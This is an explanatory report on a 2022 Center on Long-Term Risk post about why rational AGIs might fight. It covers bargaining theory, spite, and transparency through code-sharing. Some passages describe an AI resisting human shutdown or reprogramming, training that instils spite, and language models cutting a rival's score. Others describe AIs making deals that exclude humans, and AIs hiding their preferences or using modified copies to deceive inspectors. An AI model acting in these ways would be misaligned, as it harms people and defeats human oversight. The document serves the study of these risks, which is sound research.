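# When would AGIs engage in conflict? The argument that capability alone does not prevent it

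## The puzzle of conflict that leaves everyone worse off

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy, including work that takes long-term planning. Several companies are trying to build it. If more than one succeeds at about the same time, the world may contain multiple powerful AI systems with different goals and limited resources to divide. Some AI safety researchers ask whether such systems would fight each other, and especially whether they would do so when a settlement would have left them all better off.

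*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a September 2022 post by Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, argues that they might. All three were at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. The post starts from political science, where scholars have long asked when states engage in conflict, and its argument requires a little game theory.

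### Rational agents and inefficient outcomes

In the post, "rational and intelligent" agents are expected utility maximisers. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, according to how much it wants that outcome. To judge an action, it multiplies the utility of each possible result by the probability of that result and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Under this definition the agent could want anything, including money, territory, a rival's welfare or a rival's ruin.

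When the result also depends on what others do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everybody. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both players defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

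The Institute for Law & AI has published a version of this puzzle involving humanity and an AI with goals of its own. Humans want to switch the AI off or reprogram it because it uses up resources for ends they don't share. The AI has reason to resist, since either step would stop it from reaching its goals, and its resistance gives humans more reason to act quickly. Each side does best by being as aggressive as possible, whatever the other does, but the resulting fight leaves both worse off.

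Economists call an outcome like this inefficient, meaning that another possible outcome would have been better for every player. "Ex post" means that the outcome is judged afterwards, once the losses are known. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni define costly conflict as ex post inefficiency, and this report is about that kind of conflict.

The definition covers everything from a squabble that wastes a little to a war that destroys nearly everything. The post acknowledges in a footnote that this breadth is arguably a limitation.

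### Fearon's bargaining model of war

The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its modern form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars are costly, yet they keep happening. Fearon set aside two possible explanations, that leaders are irrational and that they enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. He asked whether rational leaders who do consider those costs could still end up fighting.

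Fearon argued that war is puzzling even if each side expects to gain more than it loses, because both would do better to go straight to the final settlement without fighting. He was replying to the many historians who thought most wars were easy to explain, since leaders wanted them and considered the gamble worth taking.

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. The expected value of war is then:

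- for A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.5
- for B: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.3

A does better in peace if its share is above 0.5, and B does better if its share is above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. Both sides therefore do better than in war under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A gets 0.6, for example, each side is 0.1 better off than it would expect to be by fighting. The puzzle is why rational sides would ever fight.

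The interval from 0.5 to 0.7 is the bargaining range. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of fighting, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 0.2, which is the value a war would destroy. If A is stronger, the range shifts but stays the same width. At *p* = 0.8, for example, it runs from 0.7 to 0.9. Each side's cost is measured relative to how much it values the prize, so a side that wants the prize very badly has a small *c*, which narrows the range. The range doesn't vanish as long as fighting costs something.

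Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is one true probability of A winning. The two sides may estimate it differently, but if they are rational they know that their estimates can't both be right, so they know that a range exists even when they don't know where it is.

The second concerns risk. The figures above assume that both sides are risk-neutral, and risk aversion only makes peace easier. If each side's utility is the square root of its share and war lowers neither side's utility, there is still a range of divisions that both prefer to fighting. A would accept any share above 0.36, and B would let A have up to 0.84. Risk-seeking can rule out a peaceful division. If utility is the square of the share and war again lowers each side's utility by 0.1, A needs about 0.71 of the prize to accept peace and B needs about 0.55, which add up to more than the whole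 prize. Fearon likened a leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler and doubted that many have existed, with Hitler a possible exception. His reason was that leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, but this is evidence about people who run states and tells us little about what an AI system might want.

The third assumption is that the prize can be divided. Some prizes seem indivisible, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute over which prince would take it, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. But Fearon thought that indivisibility rarely explains much by itself, since the sides can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

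Several familiar explanations of war are incomplete because they don't account for the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but not why two states would pass up a deal they both prefer. A declining power may fear a rising one, but the rising power, while still weak, has every reason to buy it off. Powell (2006) calls the remaining problem the "inefficiency puzzle of war", a phrase that the 2022 post repeats. Fearon's answer was that sides hide what they know about their strength and resolve, or can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. The post builds its longer list of causes on his answer.

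The model has since become standard teaching in AI safety, and the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* uses it to explain why negotiation can fail. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to war between AIs and humans, but he limits it to parties of roughly comparable power, a restriction that matters for AGIs too. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 1 and its costs approach 0, until it has nothing to gain from a bargain.

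The puzzle arises only if several AGIs exist at once and none can easily overpower the others. It is unclear whether that will happen. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project observed that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and described a scenario in which two rivals trail the leader by only a month. But a single system could also pull so far ahead that the others could no longer compete.

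### The post and its two claims

The post, dated 14 September 2022, is the second of three in a sequence by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They ask whether technical research aimed at conflict could achieve anything that general work on AI capabilities and alignment would not. They assume without argument that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are large enough to deserve attention. Their examples include wars between AGIs during a multipolar takeoff (a period of fast AI progress in which several powerful systems exist at once) and wars between civilisations.

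Research on preventing conflict involving AGIs would be pointless if AGIs would avoid every damaging conflict without help. The first post therefore sets out two claims, at least one of which must be true if AGIs do not avoid conflict by default. The second post examines both.

"Capabilities aren't Sufficient" is the claim that AGIs could be capable enough to get into a conflict that leaves them worse off by their own standards, but not capable enough to avoid it. Fearon's puzzle applies here because the agents miss an outcome that would be better for all of them.

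"Conflict isn't Costly" is the claim that there is no outcome all the AGIs involved would prefer to conflict. This might be true of an agent that cares only about harming its rival. Conflict in such cases isn't puzzling, because the bargaining range is empty. ("When would AGIs engage in conflict?" introduces these cases with "Conflict isn't Costly is false", but by its own definition this should read "true".) A war between such AGIs could still be a disaster for people, since it could destroy resources that humans value even if none of the AGIs regretted fighting.

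The third post describes how intent-aligned AGIs, which try to do what their overseers want, could still enter conflicts that their overseers would reject on reflection. It also discusses whether developers could make a misaligned AGI less prone to conflict, for example by changing its training early enough to keep it from becoming spiteful or risk-seeking.

The authors shortened the sequence to publish it sooner, and they describe it as an overview of definitions and concepts that is "thin on concrete examples and details". They expect few critics to deny that AGI conflict is possible, and think the real disagreements will be about how likely and how large the various conflicts are. The sequence describes possible conflicts without settling those questions, so a reader who accepts every step may still think AGI war very improbable.

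### The expectation that capable agents would settle

Fearon's model supplies the first part of a serious case that conflict between AGIs is improbable. Conflict wastes resources that the agents could have used for their own ends, and an agent good enough at planning to be dangerous should recognize this. Greater destructive power even helps prevent conflict, up to a point, because a more damaging war leaves more settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side's losses from war in the example rise from 0.1 to 0.3, the bargaining range widens from 0.5–0.7 to 0.3–0.9.

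Human states have faced the same incentives and fought anyway, so the argument needs a reason to expect better of AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer one in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs will probably have ways to establish trust that humans lack. AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or together build a third AI to represent their joint interests. This might take a lot of work, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the benefit of guaranteed deals could be enormous, which gives capable agents a reason to do it. This should not reassure humans, who could neither offer nor check such guarantees, and whom the AIs could leave out of the deal.

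Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the general idea. Clifton and his co-authors, citing private communication, state it as the hypothesis that "sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely capable at cooperating with other ...". If that is right, "Capabilities aren't Sufficient" fails for sufficiently advanced systems. It could still hold for earlier systems, which might be able to start a war but not yet be capable of negotiating peace.

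Other writers on cooperation between AI systems doubt that general ability brings skill at cooperating. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) grants that one might expect learning agents to pick up cooperation in training because it is often useful, but argues that bargaining well is a distinct skill. It points out that humans fight wars despite being otherwise competent. This comparison gives the argument some support, but less against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument depends on AIs having means of cooperating that humans never had.

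In a more recent objection, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) dispute what they call an implicit bet in current AI development that scaling up capability will eventually produce cooperation, as it has produced reasoning and coding. They imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has performed flawlessly by its own objective. Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers train and test their models in settings that don't react to them the way the world will after release.

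This is a doubt about how companies build AI today, and a defender of the super-cooperative hypothesis could answer that a really advanced system would notice the problem and correct for it. The 2022 post therefore has to explain how conflict could arise even between agents that already reason well about each other. Its argument starts from the fact that the bargaining range doesn't determine which division A and B will agree on. Both prefer any division between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, but within that range, whatever A gains comes out of B's share. A would like 0.69 and B would like 0.51, so each has a reason to press for more, and pressing too hard can lead to war.

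## How rational agents can still end up fighting

Clifton and his co-authors claim that three problems, plus a few edge cases they find implausible, account for every costly conflict between expected utility maximisers. A side that presses for more may not know where the bargaining range ends (private information) or what its rival will do (miscoordination), and it may have no assurance that a deal will last (commitment inability). Conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite, make all three problems more dangerous.

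### Private information

Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 1 and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. This time B may be weak, with a 0.2 chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 0.6 chance. B knows which it is, but A knows only that B is weak with probability 0.7. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

A weak B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from war and a strong B expects 0.5. If A offers 0.5, B accepts in either case and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.1, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.9, but a strong B fights and leaves A with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. On average the low offer earns A:

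0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

So A makes the low offer, and war follows 30% of the time. A would make this offer whenever it thought the probability that B was weak was above one third. When B turns out to be strong, A gets 0.3 instead of the 0.5 it could have had, but the low offer was still its best choice given what it knew.

A strong B cannot prevent the war just by telling A that it is strong. A weak B would say the same thing to get 0.5 instead of 0.1, so A has no reason to believe either. Fearon proved that in a model of this kind, announcements that don't themselves affect payoffs change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. Signals such as mobilising troops are more believable because a weak side might not dare to send them, but they can also bring on the war.

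In 1904, for example, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Announcing this would not have proved it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AGI whose strength depended on a secret technology would have the same problem, unless it could reveal its strength without revealing the secret.

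Private information explains some wars poorly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that 70 of the 123 civil wars begun between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. By then, the two sides usually know each other's abilities and resolve quite well. Private information also doesn't easily explain Britain's path to war in 1939, since Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Powell concluded that many wars must have a cause that would remain even if neither side had any secrets.

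### Commitment inability

Suppose that A and B have a prize of 1 to divide now and another to divide later. A would win a war now with probability 0.8, and the winner would take both prizes. B is growing stronger, so A would win a later war with probability only 0.2. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and both sides know all of this.

War now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Both would prefer a deal in which A takes the whole first prize and 0.6 of the second, since A would then have 1.6 and B 0.4. But B will have no reason to keep this deal once it is strong, because it will then need to offer A only what A could get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to A, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from war, so A attacks now.

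This calculation assumes that B makes the later offer. If A made it instead, A could push B down to the 0.7 B would expect from a later war, but peace would still be worth only 1.3 to A. Powell derived the general condition that war follows if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows by more than the war would destroy. Here B's amount grows by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, and a war would destroy 0.2.

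A attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. Fearon stressed this point about declining states. A doesn't misunderstand B's motives either, so two AGIs that could read each other's minds perfectly might still fight this war if one was improving much faster than the other.

An advantage to striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.4 if B attacked first. A then needs at least 0.6 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 0.5, which together exceed the whole prize. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars by itself. The European powers of 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of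 workable deals and so make other causes of war worse.

### Miscoordination

Two sides can also fight when they know each other's strength and can keep their promises. Suppose each side must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to insist on 0.8 of the prize or accept what is left. If one insists and the other accepts, they get 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. If both accept, they get 0.5 each, and if both insist, they fight and get nothing.

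Let *q* be the probability that the other side insists. Insisting earns 0.8(1 − *q*) on average, and accepting earns 0.2*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*). Insisting is better whenever *q* is below 0.6. If each side thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the other will insist, each expects 0.48 from insisting and 0.38 from accepting, so both insist and get nothing.

This game has peaceful equilibria, since neither side would want to switch if one insisted and the other accepted. But each side would rather be the one that insists, and they can't work out from rationality alone which of them it will be. Clifton and his co-authors' central example of catastrophic miscoordination is incompatible commitments, where both sides have bound themselves to demands that can't both be met.

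Fearon's list leaves out miscoordination because he assumed that states would find an efficient equilibrium if one existed. He did consider the stag hunt, a game in which neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to, and he thought two states could easily solve it by talking. Talking works well in the stag hunt because both sides want the same outcome. It works less well when they want different outcomes, because each side would say "I am going to insist" whatever it planned to do.

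Other political scientists have included coordination among the causes of war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, list it beside private information, commitment problems and the cost of maintaining peace. Powell, however, thought that an equilibrium with fighting is a weak explanation of war if both sides prefer another equilibrium, unless a theory explains why they would end up in the bad one. This objection does not apply to the 2022 post, because it does not assume that the agents are in equilibrium. In its account, an agent can maximise expected utility and still be wrong about what the other will do.

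### Conflict-seeking preferences

Spite is the simplest of these preferences to model. Suppose each side subtracts *a* times the other's payoff from its own, with *a* between 0 and 1, and that fighting costs each side *c*. If A gets a share *x* in peace, its utility is *x* − *a*(1 − *x*). If it fights, its expected utility is (*p* − *c*) − *a*(1 − *p* − *c*). These are equal when:

*x* = *p* − *c*(1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*)

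This is the smallest share that A will accept. By the same steps, B will let A have up to *p* + *c*(1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*). The bargaining range therefore narrows from 2*c* to 2*c*(1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*). If *c* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.5, the range shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.07. If *a* is 1, it disappears.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes two ways that spite narrows the range of deals both sides prefer to war. A spiteful agent minds its own losses less because its rival is losing too, and it values winning more because the rival then goes without. In the extreme case where A cares only about harming B, any deal that B prefers to war is worse than war for A. Another extreme case is an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement.

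Clifton and his co-authors think such extreme spite is unlikely and worry more about milder spite that adds to the other causes of conflict. In the private information example, A without spite gambles on the low offer if it thinks the probability that B is weak is above one third. If A is spiteful with *a* = 0.5, that threshold falls to one quarter.

A developer could train spite into an AI without meaning to. Suppose the developer trains agents in pairs and keeps whichever one scores higher. An agent can choose an action that gives it 10 points and its rival 12, or one that gives it 6 and its rival 3. An agent selected for its own score would learn to take the 10 points, but here the developer keeps the one that takes 6. Over many rounds, this favours agents that give up points to hurt others. Biologists have proposed similar selection pressures to explain how spite evolves.

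An agent trained in a game that rewards harming rivals might learn to do so only as a tactic for that game. The danger is that it comes to want its rivals to do badly and keeps this preference after training, when harming them is no longer rewarded. Macé and colleagues also suggest other ways an AI could become spiteful. Spite can benefit an agent because rivals give way if they believe it is willing to suffer in a fight. An AI could also copy vengeful people, or learn to threaten a punishment so harsh that no agent ever provokes it in training, so training never corrects it. But they say it is very unclear how developers' training would affect a misaligned AI's goals, and the whole argument about training depends on that connection.

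The measurements so far are mixed. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) asked eight language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, to choose among four pairs of scores, one for the model and one for a rival model. In one version, the options included 5 points for the model and 7 for the rival, 4 for the model and 1 for the rival, and −1 for the model and −6 for the rival. Each model could change its answer after being told whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing a choice the rival had supposedly made. Some models gave up points to reduce the rival's score, while others maximised their own.

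This is weaker evidence of spite than it looks. The instructions presented the game as an evaluation and the researchers told each model who was leading, so a model that was only trying to win would also have cut its rival's score. *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor's research plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies a stricter test, under which a system prefers a result only if it acts to bring that result about across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training. Researchers also have to distinguish spite from useful behaviour such as punishing a rival to deter it.

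Results from older economics games point the other way. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models with people. In the dictator game, where one player divides some money and the other has no say, all the models except Llama gave away more than people did. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, so turning down a small sum means giving up money to hurt the other player. All the models except DeepSeek would accept less than people would. This suggests that language models aren't spiteful by default, but neither study tested a model trained to outscore its rivals.

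### Is the list complete?

In an appendix, Clifton and his co-authors argue informally that their list is exhaustive. They divide conflicts by whether the agents are in equilibrium. Equilibrium requires each agent to know the others' strategies, but not their private information.

"When would AGIs engage in conflict?" begins with games in which every equilibrium is inefficient. For cases where no one has private information, it uses a theorem that Kalai and colleagues published in 2010. The theorem covers agents that can draw lots together and make conditional commitments, which are binding promises whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. Such agents can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. If they have no efficient equilibrium, then, they must be unable to make these commitments or unable to draw lots over a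 prize they can't divide. If someone has private information, the remaining explanation is that the agents can't or won't disclose it.

In all other games, an efficient equilibrium exists, but agents that fight have missed it. They may be stuck in a worse equilibrium, which the authors think unlikely, or they may not be in equilibrium because one agent has guessed wrong about another's strategy. The second possibility is miscoordination, except in one case that the authors also find implausible, where an agent might refuse all cooperation because it fears meeting a rival that punishes cooperators and spares defectors.

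The argument is complete partly because miscoordination covers almost any wrong guess about another agent's strategy, whatever the reason. Because the category is so broad, we can't infer from the list how often AGIs would guess wrongly.

"When would AGIs engage in conflict?" also dismisses bad equilibria too quickly. The insisting game has a third equilibrium, in which each side insists with probability 0.6. Each then expects 0.32 whether it insists or accepts, so neither gains by switching, and they clash 36% of the time. Two identical AGIs that reasoned in the same way, and had no way to settle which should give way, might well end up there. They would do better to toss a coin for the right to insist, but they would need to agree on the coin and stick to the result.

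A more serious gap concerns beliefs about strength. Suppose A and B have the same information, but each thinks it would win a war with probability 0.7. If the prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1, each expects 0.6 from fighting, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. Neither is hiding information or mistaken about what the other will do. Fearon ruled this case out with a strict definition of rationality, under which agents with the same information must reach the same probabilities. The post's definition requires only that agents maximise *subjective* expected utility, which allows them to start from different assumptions. Two AGIs built in different ways could disagree like this about a new weapon that has never been used in war, and it isn't clear where their conflict would go on the list.

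The cost of staying at peace can also lead to war, because a state may prefer fighting once to paying forever for the forces that deter an attack. Powell described this as a separate mechanism, but it is a form of commitment inability, since the state would not need those forces if its rival could bind itself not to attack.

### Indivisible prizes

The post leaves Fearon's third explanation of war, indivisible prizes, off its main list. Its example is two countries that both want a holy site. They could draw lots, but the loser would have no reason to give up the site unless something bound it to the result, so the underlying problem is commitment inability.

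Powell had made the same argument more generally. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, the prize is worth 1, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War would then give A an expected 0.5 and B an expected 0.3. If the sides instead hold a lottery that gives A the prize with probability 0.6, A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4. The lottery gives each side the same chance of winning as war would, without the costs, so both prefer it even if they enjoy risk.

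Clifton and his co-authors take a different view in a footnote to the post, where they claim that if rational agents fight because a prize is indivisible, the conflict "is not inefficient for them". They promise to look at such cases in the next part, but that part covers spite and unforgiving agents, not indivisible prizes. Their appendix, however, lists "Indivisibility and inability to randomize" among the causes of inefficient outcomes.

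The two statements are consistent only if "inefficient" means something different in each. Suppose the sides can't draw lots, so one of them must get everything. Before the war, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, so neither would agree to get nothing. No available settlement is better for both than fighting, which seems to be what the footnote means. But the post defines costly conflict by the result. If A wins the war, it ends up with 0.9 and B with −0.1, and both would have been better off if B had handed over the site at the start. The war was therefore inefficient by the post's definition, so the appendix is right and the footnote is wrong. The error barely affects the overall argument, because indivisibility can go under commitment inability, where Powell put it.

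### What the assumption of rationality leaves out

Everything on the list applies to agents that maximise expected utility, so the list leaves out ordinary mistakes. Two sides with the same facts may disagree about who would win because the question is too complicated for them. Fearon suspected that this matters more than his own theory allowed. If leaders were fully rational, a rival's tough stand should sometimes persuade them that they are less likely to win than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. AGIs might be better than human leaders at judging their chances, but early ones could still make such mistakes.

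The assumption also treats each side as a single agent with one set of preferences. Powell describes wars that a unified state would have avoided, but that happen because factions within the state can't make binding deals with each other. An AGI that answered to a divided company or government could end up in conflict for the same reason. Taylor also notes that powerful AI systems may not be best described as pursuing stable goals, and suggests working out what would make other kinds of systems prone to conflict.

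## Would transparency and binding commitments prevent conflict?

Private information and commitment inability are both failures of trust, in which one side can't prove how strong it is or that it will keep a promise. AI systems might be able to prove both, because others could read and copy their code. Clifton and colleagues accept that sufficiently capable agents could avoid some kinds of conflict this way, but they don't think such proof would be enough to deal with miscoordination or conflict-seeking preferences.

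### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the other's text before acting. Both players cooperate if they each submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

The programs match, so both players cooperate and get 3 each in the version described earlier. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It assumes that the players actually run the programs they have shown each other.

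The same method works in other games. A player's threat point is the most it can get when all the other players try to minimize its payoff, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could get by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. The programs carry out the agreed actions if all the programs match, and punish any player whose program is different.

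Players can sometimes do better by coordinating their choices than by choosing independently. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. When the players randomise separately, the highest equal payoff they can get is 3.125 each on average, by each fighting with probability 5/8. If they toss a shared coin to decide who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

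*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) added such lotteries. Its theorem covers any payoffs the game allows that give each player at least its threat point. The 2022 post uses this theorem to argue that its list of causes is complete. Neither agent has to trust the other's coin, because each can pick heads or tails at random and let the result depend on whether the picks match, so neither can skew it alone.

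Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates only if the other spouse's lawyer is also flexible. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so both spouses can hire one and settle.

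Tennenholtz's program is fragile, since one extra space in the rival's copy would make it defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed programs that cooperate without needing identical code. The simplest kind cooperates only if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

Two such programs would cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove S, and both programs cooperate.

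### Proving strength to a rival

These results concern agents with no secrets about their strength. The economists Grossman and Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that people with secrets may reveal them voluntarily if they can prove them.

Suppose B's chance of winning a war against A is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, each equally likely, and B can let inspectors in to check. A offers B a share of the prize equal to its estimate of that chance. If B never admitted inspectors, A would offer 0.4, so a B with a 0.6 chance does better by letting them in. A then takes a refusal to mean that B's chance is 0.2 or 0.4, and offers 0.3. That gives a B with a 0.4 chance a reason to admit inspectors too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with only the weakest B refusing, so A can infer B's chance from a refusal.

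Transparency can fail to prevent conflict if inspection is expensive, or if one side thinks the other might be strong but unable to prove it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes another failure, in which inspectors learn too much. For example, a country has an army that may be weak or strong, and a weak point at one of two sites. Anyone who inspects the army also learns where the weak point is.

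We can add this to the earlier example, where B was strong with probability 0.3 and A made a single offer. Suppose that if A raids the right site, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.2, while if A raids the wrong site, A loses 0.15. If A has to guess, it loses 0.025 on average, so it doesn't raid. If a strong B admits inspectors, A offers it 0.5 and then raids the right site, which leaves B with 0.3. B would get 0.5 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out. A then makes its low offer, and they fight.

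### Conditional disclosure

B would let the inspectors in if it could be sure that A wouldn't use what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore studied agents with devices that control what the agents disclose and do, and that can make both depend on the other agents' devices. They proved that such agents can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each agent at least what it could expect if the others were punishing it.

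The proof resembles Tennenholtz's. The players choose a target outcome and submit matching devices. If all the devices match, the players reveal their private information to each other and carry out the target. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information among themselves, reveal nothing to that player, and punish it. The deviator has to respond to the punishment without the others' information. By assumption, it does no better this way than under the target, so nobody gains by deviating.

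In the example, the target could be for A to give a strong B 0.55 and a weak B 0.1, and never to raid. A's average payoff would be:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.765

A now does better than the 0.72 it expected from the low offer. A strong B gets 0.55 instead of 0.5, a weak B gets the same as before, and there is no war. A weak B would like to pass for a strong one, but A makes the higher offer only after verifying B's strength. If A had to rely on B's word, the deal would also have to remove any reason for B to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this requirement can make efficient bargaining impossible.

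The devices in this proof cooperate only with an exact match, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a more flexible program. It simulates the other program and, if that program would disclose and cooperate, does the same. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so with a small probability *ε*, each cooperates without checking. A rival can exploit this, but gains at most *u*((1 − *ε*)<sup>−2</sup> − 1), where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. If *ε* is 0.01, that is about 2% of *u*. The programs also need a shared source of randomness. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that without one, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

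DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal standard. It requires agents to be more transparent and better able to make binding commitments than any human institution or AI system was when they wrote.

### Getting a true copy

An AI that shares its source code to show what it has committed to may also reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI could put a copy of itself in a shared, sealed box. The copies would read each other's full code but could do nothing outside the box except tell the original AIs what each AI's commitment device would do and disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything that a device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

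Some of the hardware for this kind of transparency exists. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. They can also give outsiders cryptographic proof of which code is running inside. In one of the paper's examples, two countries send generals to inspect each other's bases and negotiate the result of a war between them, and the generals then forget what they saw. Human generals can't forget on demand, but an AI running in such an environment might be able to. The protection isn't perfect, since attackers have extracted secrets from these chips by measuring their timing and memory use.

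A harder problem is that a box can prove which program is running inside it, but not that the same program controls the weapons outside. Better chips alone would not solve this.

In the comments under "When would AGIs engage in conflict?", a reader asked how an AGI would know that it had received a true copy of its rival. DiGiovanni called this an important question and conceded that the case for optimism can be "a bit overstated" when it passes over the practical difficulties. The papers DiGiovanni knew of on programs that read each other's code didn't explain how an agent could get enough evidence that the code was real. The post had assumed that AGIs might find a way that humans can't anticipate, but they might equally find new ways to deceive each other. DiGiovanni wasn't sure whether verification or deception would benefit more as agents became smarter.

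Another comment pointed out that a simulated AI might realise it was in a simulation and hide its real preferences. Even direct access to the machine a rival is speaking from wouldn't be enough to verify its preferences, because that machine could be running a modified copy while a more powerful original stayed elsewhere. The inspector might have to track every copy, including offline ones set to start up later. A trusted third party could help by running the servers, but two AGIs close to war may not have one.

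AI safety writers also discuss "value handshakes", in which two AIs jointly build a successor that carries out a treaty between them. Its goals would be a compromise, probably weighted by how much each side could have won by fighting. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a version of this, in which a third AI represents the two sides' joint interests. Each side can watch the successor being built, so neither has to understand the other's mind. A successor that controlled both sides' resources could also keep a deal that one side would later want to break, as in the earlier case where B was growing stronger. But each side would still need to know that the other had handed over everything, with no hidden forces or copies.

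Even an accurate copy of a program's code may be too hard to understand. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search for proofs of limited length about each other. Some programs cooperate only because their own search finds nothing. To predict this, another program has to prove that the search will fail, and the paper shows that such a proof doesn't always fit within the same length limit. A rival can therefore see all of a cooperative program's code and still be unable to confirm that it will cooperate.

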